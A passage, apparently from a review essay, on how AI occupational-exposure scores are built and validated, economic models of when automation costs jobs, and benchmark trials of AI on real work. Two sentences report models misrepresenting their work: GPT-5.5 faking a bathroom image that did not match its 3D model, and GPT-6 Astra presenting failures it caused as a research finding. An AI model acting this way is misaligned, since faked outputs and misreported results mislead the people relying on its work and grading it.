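Controlling for telework may also remove part of AI's effect on vacancies, because screen work suits both home working and AI. The control therefore does not show that AI had no effect. Lambert and Schindler, who studied early-career hiring, also found telework and AI hard to separate. But a study of vacancies that doesn't account for telework has not ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation for its results.

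### AI or cognitive work

The scores' overlap with remote work may be part of a broader overlap with cognitive work. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that two of the most cited scores largely measure how much cognitive ability a job requires. Across 773 occupations, Felten, Raj and Seamans' score had a correlation of 0.85 with an index of cognitive abilities, and Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 score had a correlation of 0.70. Occupations with higher scores tend to pay more, but this relationship reversed when Rai controlled for cognitive content. Controlling for the routineness of the work made little difference.

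Language models read, write and calculate, so a sensible exposure score should put paralegals above roofers and can correlate highly with cognitive work. This correlation becomes a problem when a researcher uses the score to explain what happened to paralegals. Cognitive jobs also differ from manual ones in education, pay and the kinds of firm that offer them, so any shock that hits office work can look like an effect of AI.

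Webb's patent score did not follow this pattern. It correlated only 0.13 with cognitive abilities and almost not at all with the other two scores. These low correlations do not make it a better measure of AI exposure, and Rai describes its validity as untested. Rai's study is a single-author working paper and would be weak evidence on its own, but a larger analysis found much the same split between the scores.

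*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (Ogut and Yin, 2026) compares Felten and colleagues' score, Webb's score and ratings by four language models. With each one, Ogut and Yin estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations, using 8.9 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. They report that the estimates differ by a factor of eleven. This is slightly misleading because it compares −0.262, from Claude 4.5's ratings, with a number close to zero, +0.023, from Webb's score. The other five estimates all lie between −0.262 and −0.197.

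A factor analysis, a method for finding a common source behind several measures, supported treating Webb's score separately. The other five scores each had a correlation of at least 0.90 with one common factor, while Webb's correlation was 0.07. Ogut and Yin concluded that Webb's score measures something else and combined the other five into one corrected score.

Ogut and Yin then compared the corrected score with a 2024 survey of AI use at work. Across 333 occupations, the score had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the share of workers who said they used AI. Some gap is natural, since people may not yet use AI for everything it can do. But the score had a rank correlation of 0.868 with a general index they built from 232 O*NET characteristics, without any AI exposure scores. The index runs from strength and manual dexterity at one end to reading, programming and email at the other.

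Ogut and Yin treat the 0.868 as support for their score, because the index was made without a language model. But it also supports Rai's complaint, because somebody who knew nothing about AI could have put occupations in nearly the same order by separating physical work from work with words and computers.

Correcting the scores did not make the employment estimate reliable either. The combined estimate was −0.239, and Ogut and Yin calculate that differences in how the five scores stretch or compress the scale could shift it by only about 1 per cent. But highly exposed occupations gained employment in 2020 and 2021, when office work moved home, which made the later years look worse by comparison. Without those two years, the estimate was +0.042 and not statistically significant, so they do not present the result as an effect of AI.

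Henseke and colleagues provide better evidence that scores contain some information specific to AI. They compared workers within the same broad occupational class and found that those at the 75th percentile of exposure were 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI software than those at the 25th. Exposure had no clear relationship with using automated machinery. When they also accounted for workers' other digital tools, the difference in AI use fell to 14.9 points, so about a third of the relationship seems to reflect digital work in general. In a separate check, accounting for nine existing exposure measures reduced the original difference only to 15.4 points. However, a score that predicts AI use well may not predict who loses work.

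### When scores agree and when they do not

Researchers often defend a new score by showing that it agrees with older ones. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, created an exposure score for AI agents, which can carry out a sequence of tasks without a person stepping in. Across the occupations they could match, it correlated at 0.84 with Felten and colleagues' score and at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues'. Gupta and Kumar took this as evidence that their score measures something real.

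However, their score, like Felten and colleagues', starts from how strong AI is in the human abilities O*NET lists. Two scores built from the same material in a similar way will tend to agree even if the method is wrong. Comparing them can catch a calculation error, but their agreement gives little independent support for the assumptions they share.

Such a check can miss a problem with a single occupation's score, as the correlation of 0.84 did with judges. Gupta and Kumar's score puts judges level with credit analysts at the top of its ranking. The method lowers the score for tasks that involve legal responsibility or personal contact, but it finds these tasks by searching for keywords. "Sentence defendants in criminal cases" contained none of the keywords, so the method did not lower its score. Gupta and Kumar found the problem themselves when they tried a broader set of search terms,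 and they acknowledge that the score ignores judges' constitutional protections.

Across 296 pairs of occupation and region, however, the score's correlation with the change in employment between 2023 and 2024 was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gupta and Kumar suggest that the data came too early in the spread of AI agents to show an effect. Cronbach and Meehl said researchers must test a new hypothesis like this on new data. Gupta and Kumar's test, set in advance, is whether the correlation for 2024 to 2025 is more negative than −0.15, and they promised to report the result either way.

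Scores that disagree can still be useful if they measure different things. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared measures of computer use, routine work, robots, machine learning and language models. On average, one score explained only 11 per cent of the variation in another. There is no reason why exposure to warehouse robots should match exposure to ChatGPT, though such low agreement would be a serious problem for scores of the same technology.

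Frank and colleagues tested how well these scores predicted the risk of receiving unemployment benefits, using US records from 2010 to 2020. The best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7 per cent of the variation in that risk between occupations, states and months. Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 per cent. A weighted combination explained 29.8 per cent. It started from twelve measures, although Lund and colleagues mention five. Adding the scores to a model that already contained education, skills, state, year and season raised the variation explained from 57.4 to 75.5 per cent.

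Frank and colleagues interpret the extra 18.1 points as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, while saying that they have not established cause. Even this interpretation calls for caution, because they had unemployment records for only about two dozen broad groups, such as sales or construction workers. With so few groups, a dozen measures can largely distinguish one from another, and so may pick up whatever makes construction workers more likely to lose their jobs than teachers. Computer use had the largest weight in the combination, and the score for language models had a negative weight. The records end before ChatGPT was released, so the result cannot show that any score predicts unemployment caused by generative AI.

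### Ageing scores and proposed repairs

Scores go out of date as AI improves, but asking a newer model to rate the tasks again does not necessarily fix them. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin and colleagues as warning that re-rating introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores. The new scores differ from the old ones both because AI has changed and because the rater has changed.

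Changing the AI model that rates exposure can shift the scores enough to hide changes in AI itself. In Henseke and colleagues' test, average exposure fell from 0.40 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.29 with its later Gemini 3.1 Pro. If this drop were read as a trend, it would mean that AI became less useful during a period when it improved rapidly. The average for OpenAI's models rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35.

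Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, propose giving the rater evidence about what AI can do. Their system searches more than 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for passages relevant to a task. A language model then chooses a label using these passages and O*NET data on working conditions, such as how often people in the occupation talk face to face.

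The evidence made the labels much more stable. When the researchers raised the model's temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its answers more random, more than 20 per cent of labels changed without the evidence, compared with fewer than 1.6 per cent with it. When the two methods gave different labels, human and AI judges preferred the one based on evidence in over 72 per cent of cases. The evidence also raised the scores' correlation with observed use of Anthropic's AI model Claude by 3.5 to 9.2 per cent, depending on the rating model.

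Stability across temperatures is useful, but a model that reads the same articles every time can be consistently wrong, especially if the articles repeat a company's claims about its own product. The AI judges saw the reasoning as well as the label, and reasoning that cites evidence may look more convincing even when the label is wrong. The correlation with Claude use improved only slightly.

Claude use is also an imperfect measure, both because Claude's users differ from the workforce and because a task counts as used only if the 2023 scores rated it as exposed. An E0 task would get a zero even if people used Claude for it every day. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) similarly argues that a hybrid score combining feasibility with usage cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption.

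The same three researchers later built an index that others can recalculate as AI changes. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses seven models that anyone can download to rate 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The researchers keep every output, so they can compare two editions of the index task by task. They also tested the retrieved evidence separately from a calibration step that gives more weight to models whose ratings match Claude use.

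The combined ratings ranked tasks better than the 2023 scores did, judged against Claude use and a separate classification of physical tasks. Part of the improvement came from using a finer scale than 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding evidence and instructions to find the slowest part of each task mainly changed the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. The new level may be more accurate, but this can't be checked because the true level is unknown.

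Most of the difference between the new labels and the 2023 ones concerned tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. The calibrated index classifies fewer workers as exposed than the 2023 scores did if these tasks count half, as they did in 2023, and more if they count for nothing. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right weight and recommend publishing results for several weights.

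Henseke and colleagues estimated which weight best fits current use, based on workers' reports of using AI in 2023–24. Their estimates averaged about 0.33, excluding one model with an extreme result, although a weight of 0.5 predicted use almost equally well. A government planning training for 2030 would need a different weight, based on a guess about how much of the missing software firms will have built by then.

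## Economic models of when an exposed task costs a job

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would not show whether a firm that saves labour ends up with fewer workers. When each unit of output needs less work, it becomes cheaper to produce, and buyers may want more of it. Employment can therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another that is equally exposed, and economists have built several models to explain why.

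### How demand decides the simplest case

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of a service to 0.75 of its old level. If labour is the only cost and firms pass the whole saving on to buyers, the price also falls to 0.75 of its old level. The elasticity of demand, *e*, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At *e* = 2, a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about 2 per cent. If *e* is the same at every price, sales grow to 0.75⁻ᵉ times their old level. Employment is labour per unit multiplied by sales, so it becomes 0.75 × 0.75⁻ᵉ = 0.75¹⁻ᵉ times its old level.

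| Employment compared with its old level | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms pass on the whole saving | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Firms pass on half of the saving | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The same technology can cut employment by 13 per cent or raise it by a third, depending only on the buyers. But each assumption hides something:

- Full pass-through hides profit. If firms keep half of the saving, the price falls only to 0.875, and the gain of a third at *e* = 2 becomes a loss of 2 per cent.
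- Treating labour as the only cost hides rent, equipment and the price of the AI itself. If labour is half of the total cost and the other costs stay the same, the results match the second row of the table.
- A constant *e* hides saturation. Buyers may respond strongly to a first price cut and hardly at all to a third, because they already have as much as they want.
- Counting labour in identical hours hides which tasks AI takes over, and who is able to do the rest.

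Analysts can also easily use the wrong elasticity. A firm that cuts its prices can win customers from its rivals, so its sales respond more than the industry's do, and some of the jobs it adds are jobs its rivals lose. In customer service, callers usually pay nothing, so the relevant elasticity measures how much more service the employer chooses to offer when each call costs less.

### When saved time improves the remaining tasks

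Most exposure scores add up a job's tasks as if each could be done well or badly without affecting the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead assumes that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one task done badly can ruin the result. The name comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 economic model and refers to the O-ring seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

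*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, models how automating some of a worker's tasks changes output. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* × *h*/*n*, where *a* is the worker's productivity. Output is the product of these qualities, (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. If machines take over *k* tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the other *n* − *k*, and output becomes θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

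In an example job with four tasks, each done at quality 1, output is also 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality θ, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three. Their combined quality rises to 1.33³, or 2.37, and output becomes 2.37θ. Output rises if θ is above 0.42, so a machine less than half as good as the worker can still increase output.

This depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. A customer service representative with a third more time for an angry caller may not calm him any better. If extra time did not improve quality, output would be θ, and would rise only if the machine were better than the worker.

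An exposure score based on this model would need to include how much each remaining task improves when workers have more time for it. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), calls for the data this requires, including records of how long workers spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, and measures of the quality of the remaining work. The results are still theoretical. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. The argument is stronger for pay than for headcount, because a firm whose workers each produce more may still need fewer of them if demand is inelastic.

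The best evidence that the arrangement of exposed tasks matters comes from Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* distinguishes an occupation's average exposure from how concentrated that exposure is in particular tasks. Suppose two jobs each have ten equal tasks and an average exposure of 0.3. In the first job every task scores 0.3, while in the second three tasks score 1 and seven score 0. A worker in the second job can shift her time to the seven unexposed tasks, but the first job has no unexposed tasks. The paper contrasts a customer service chatbot, which affects most of a representative's tasks, with software that files expense reports.

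The researchers used résumés from 2010 to 2023 to find employees who built AI applications, then matched those applications to the O*NET tasks of other jobs in the same firm. A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure, a typical difference between jobs, cut an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A one-standard-deviation rise in concentration increased the share by about 7.5 per cent. Because firms do not adopt AI at random, the researchers used differences in how many AI graduates came from the universities where each firm usually recruited. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the loss in exposed occupations.

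These results mostly predate generative AI. The method also misses firms that buy AI from outside, which is how a call centre would normally get a chatbot. But concentration is the easiest missing variable to add to a score, because the 2023 task labels already show roughly whether exposure is limited to some of an occupation's tasks or spread across all of them, and β can be the same in both cases.

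### The expertise left in the job

Automation can also change who is qualified for a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain. If software removes the easiest tasks, fewer people qualify for what is left, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the hardest tasks lets more people qualify, which lowers pay and raises employment.

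Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work was well suited to computers. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as recording transactions and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | US jobs, 1980 | US jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
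| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

A study that measured only job losses would classify bookkeepers as the workers harmed by computers and miss the fall in inventory clerks' pay.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured a task's expertise by the words in its description, on the theory that specialists use rare, field-specific words. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and occupations that lost tasks shrank. An exposure score would therefore need to count the exposed tasks and rate how much expertise each one requires compared with the rest of the occupation.

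Another possible explanation for the bookkeepers is that computers made them so productive that firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Autor and Thompson's model excludes this by assuming an elasticity above 1, but they accept that it is plausible. Their data also end before ChatGPT. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), Autor acknowledged in a talk that the framework cannot fully predict AI's effects, partly because nobody yet knows which tasks AI will remove. In a call centre, AI that handles the simple queries would leave representatives with harder work, while AI that supplies their replies would open the job to people with less training.

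### Why the order of tasks matters

O*NET does not record the order in which workers do their tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that this order can determine whether AI is worth using. In their model, a person has to check what AI produces. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last one. The expected human time for a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds, because the AI must try again after each failure.

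One of their examples has two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand. Prompting the AI and checking its output takes 6 minutes, but the AI succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, so the expected time with AI is 6/0.7, or about 8.6 minutes. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and far longer with AI.

| Order of steps | Steps done by AI | Total human time |
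|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard, easy, hard | None | 28 minutes |
| Easy, easy, hard, hard | Both easy steps | 24.2 minutes |

When the easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and the pair takes 6/0.7², or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16. The two jobs contain the same steps, so they would get the same exposure score.

In this model, gradual progress in AI can also cause a sudden change in how many steps it does. The chain becomes worthwhile when the AI's success rate on each easy step passes about 61 per cent, so an improvement from 60 to 62 per cent would take AI from doing none of the steps to doing half of them. A chain can also include a step that people do more cheaply, because giving that step to a person would interrupt the chain and require another check.

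Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining the 2023 exposure ratings with records of how people use Claude. They took the order of tasks from business processes that practitioners had documented and, for O*NET occupations, from a language model. Steps done with AI formed consecutive blocks more often than would be expected by chance. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step when it did the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were more scattered had less AI use.

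This supports the model's account of where people use AI, but it does not measure employment. Some of the clustering could also come from groups of workers who are keen on AI and use it for all neighboring tasks. The model assumes that checking a long chain takes no more effort than checking its last step, which may be optimistic. For example, a corrected bill can look right even if the AI opened the wrong customer's account three steps earlier. A score based on this model would need data on the order of tasks, the AI's reliability at each one and the time it takes to check the result.

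### Work that firms cannot easily split

A firm can take billing queries away from a customer service representative only if a person can handle complaints without having dealt with the bill. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI can either assist with one task or do it alone while a person does the other. If splitting the tasks is cheap, the bundle is weak. AI then takes over one task, and employment falls if demand is inelastic enough. If splitting them is expensive, the bundle is strong, and AI assists the worker, who still does both tasks.

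According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk, a bundle of tasks can be strong because the tasks must happen together, because doing one provides knowledge needed for another, or because the employer can judge only their joint result. Garicano's example of a strong bundle is the job of a radiologist, who reads scans but also consults surgeons and talks to patients. Customer service looks like a weaker bundle. Representatives already pass unresolved complaints to another department, so firms have evidently found ways to split the work.

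The missing variable is the cost of separating each exposed task from the rest of the job. The model is theoretical, and Garicano said in the talk that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking. Without an independent measure of that cost, the explanation risks becoming circular, because any job that survives could be called a strong bundle after the fact. Researchers could avoid this by measuring, before AI arrives, how often workers hand over unfinished work and how many mistakes follow.

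*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a strong bundle can preserve a senior job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. AI can also weaken a bundle by preserving the context that people normally lose when they hand work over. For example, a good automatic summary of a customer's history makes it easier to split a representative's job, even if the AI never speaks to a customer.

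### When automation is worth paying for

In all of these models, a firm will automate a task only if doing so saves money. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond AI Exposure* that only a minority of the tasks computer vision could do were worth automating at then-current costs. The price of running AI has since fallen sharply.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026), Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The annual decline ranges from 7–10-fold on game-based puzzles to 16–19-fold on mathematics, and it slows as more time passes after a level of performance is first reached.

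The two findings are not directly comparable. Roodman and Bye use benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and they warn that benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A firm also has costs besides computing. Suppose a representative costs $5 per billing query. An AI system costs $1.30 per query, made up of 30 cents for computing and $1 for staff time to check its work. Connecting it to the billing system costs another $2 million up front. The system pays for itself after about 541,000 queries. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper, the cost per query falls only to $1.02, and the break-even point falls to about 503,000 queries.

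Better and cheaper AI may reduce the other costs too, because a second model can do some of the checking and AI can write some of the connecting software. If checking and connection costs also halved, the firm would break even at about 223,000 queries. So the 2024 result is a poor reason to expect slow automation now, but a 13-fold fall in benchmark prices does not make automation 13 times cheaper.

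### When AI covers nearly the whole job

In most of these models, the tasks that AI leaves to workers protect their jobs. The argument for large displacement is that AI may eventually leave them almost none. The O-ring example with four tasks shows how abruptly that protection could end. Suppose machines already do three of the tasks and the worker spends all her time on the fourth, where she reaches quality 4. The firm can keep her or give the last task to a machine.

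| Machine quality, θ | Output with the worker | Output without her | What she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

As the machines' quality rises from 1 to 3, the worker becomes nine times as valuable, but she adds nothing when it reaches 4. Rising pay in an exposed occupation is therefore weak evidence that its workers' jobs are safe.

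Firms also have more reason to automate a job's last remaining task than its first. The essay from Imas's newsletter gives the example of a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if nineteen other tasks still need a person, but it saves the whole wage if no other tasks remain. Jobs with few tasks could therefore be at risk even if their exposure scores are low. The essay cites the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks, since reliable self-driving would remove most of a long-haul driver's work at once.

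Rising demand protects jobs less as AI saves more labour. Gans reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, people will do the other 10 per cent and become far more productive. If that cuts the labour needed per unit to a tenth, sales must rise tenfold to keep employment level. At a demand elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall to 32 per cent of its old level. Once AI can do the whole job, even a tenfold rise in sales may not create any work for people. Amodei has also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026).

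The disagreement is largely about how many jobs AI will eventually cover this completely. Garicano expects jobs made up of clean, easily checked tasks to remain a few per cent of the total, and most careers to combine tasks that AI cannot separate. That forecast could be wrong if AI becomes able to handle the messy parts of jobs too. New kinds of work may also appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation, but they will employ people only if firms cannot assign them directly to AI.

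Even if AI could do every task, people could still find work, because computing power is limited and firms may prefer to use it for other tasks. But a firm has little reason to pay a person more than AI would cost for the same work. If AI can do an hour of a representative's work for $2, the firm may be willing to employ her only at a wage she would refuse.

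## Trials of AI on real work

Researchers can test how much of a job AI can already do by giving it tasks from the job and comparing its work with a professional's, rather than asking a rater whether AI could do them. Lund and colleagues consider such tests an advance in measuring exposure. But the results depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39 per cent on one new test of "economically valuable" work and 1.7 per cent on another.

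### GDPval and the cost of checking

The higher score comes from OpenAI's own test, *GDPval*, for which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP and chose the occupations with the largest total wages in each, excluding any in which fewer than 60 per cent of O*NET tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. In one task, described in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a service representative at a government agency has to write an email answering a question about a retirement savings plan.

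Other professionals from the same occupation ranked the AI's work against the human work, with the labels removed. On a subset of 220 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated at least as good as the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties). Graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, so taste probably affects the scores. Graders could also sometimes recognise the AI's work by its style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

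The time AI saves depends on review time as well as win rate, because somebody has to check the AI's work before using it. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who tries AI once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if the result is not good enough. Her expected time is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the AI's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the AI's win rate and *H* is the time she needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 minutes, *w* was 0.39 and *H* was 404 minutes. Her expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes her 1.12 times as fast as she is alone. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert if review and failed attempts are ignored. The older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 per cent, would have slowed her down.

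Trying AI first saves time only if *wH* is greater than *M* + *R*. This test may be too strict, since work can lose the comparison and still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 per cent of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that share of the losing work, she would be about 2.2 times as fast as before. But roughly 3 per cent of the failures were catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, and the calculation does not include the harm these would do.

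GDPval's requests also state what the client wants, so AI doesn't have to find out. When the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. New employees often get incomplete requests too, but they can ask a colleague for the missing details.

### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tested AI on work that freelancers had already done. They gathered 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects range from product animations and floor plans to music arrangements. The freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each project, although half the projects took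 11.5 hours or less.

Three graders decided by majority vote whether the AI's work was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so it tended to succeed on cheaper ones. Some failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes.

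Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4 per cent of the time and treat this as evidence of high reliability. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because graders rejected almost every project. Two graders who each accepted 3 per cent of projects at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers also audited every piece of AI work that graders had passed, which was a better safeguard against overstating success.

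The 2.5 per cent figure is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's product page for a later model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 41.3 per cent for that model, 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates the 41.3 per cent figure to 9 November 2026 and warns against reading it as the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove.

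Part of the rise came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first evaluations limited AI to one hour and provided little relevant software. For Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications and added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. But better conditions alone did not help much, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4 per cent with a longer time limit and more software than the first models had.

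The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with AI. It tuned the automated judge on earlier models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not match its actual 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI still did poorly. The automated judge ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it can help track progress, but it cannot establish how many projects AI completes.

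### Why GPT-5 scored 39 and 1.7 per cent

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Best score at publication | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later high score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

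The type of work probably explains most of the gap. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, which language models do well. The freelance projects mostly require visual or audio products, and AI has been weaker at making these and at using the software people make them with. When AI systems completed freelance projects successfully in 2025, the work was often a report, a data visualisation or a simple audio or image task.

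Task length is a less convincing explanation, although Brand and Burnham give it some weight. Win rates in GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people needed for them increased. Brand and Burnham also reviewed a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours. The best score on it in February 2026 was 30 per cent, far below GDPval's. Its designers had made the tasks hard for AI and surrounded the relevant files with irrelevant ones.

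A project can also fail because of a single part. Suppose a project has ten parts, and AI does each one acceptably 69 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the project about 2 per cent of the time. If its success rate on each part rose to 92 per cent, it would complete the project about 43 per cent of the time. Real projects are not this simple, but the example shows how a score can stay near zero while AI improves and then rise quickly.

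Both tests leave out much computer-based work. GDPval excludes tasks that need conversation, personal information, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves a team or continuing client contact, and work that graders could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

### When an employer sets the standard

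Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) argued that using complex benchmarks such as GDPval to anticipate job automation is fundamentally flawed. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, instead tried AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch later expanded the exercise to other staff. The October 2026 round tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

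Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored each result against the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. This does not mean they were 65 per cent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements, and a person would still have to find and correct what they got wrong. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

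By November, newer models had come out, and Epoch repeated its test with six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Ranking at the top of the index therefore did not mean that a model could do Epoch's work unaided. However, the tasks all came from one research organisation, and the result might be different at a law firm or a call centre.

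The finding that no model passed also depends on which tasks stayed in the test. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the remaining tasks even as it takes over more of the job.

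### Developers who felt faster

Many workers use AI to help with a task rather than to do all of it, so measuring the benefit requires knowing how long the same kind of work takes without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, tested this with experienced open-source software developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) later reported that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers nevertheless believed AI had sped them up.

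METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks when using AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out that AI had no effect on speed.

METR considers the true speed-up likely to be larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10 per cent of the time on five and 80 per cent on the other five. The true saving is 45 per cent,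 but if she submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10 per cent.

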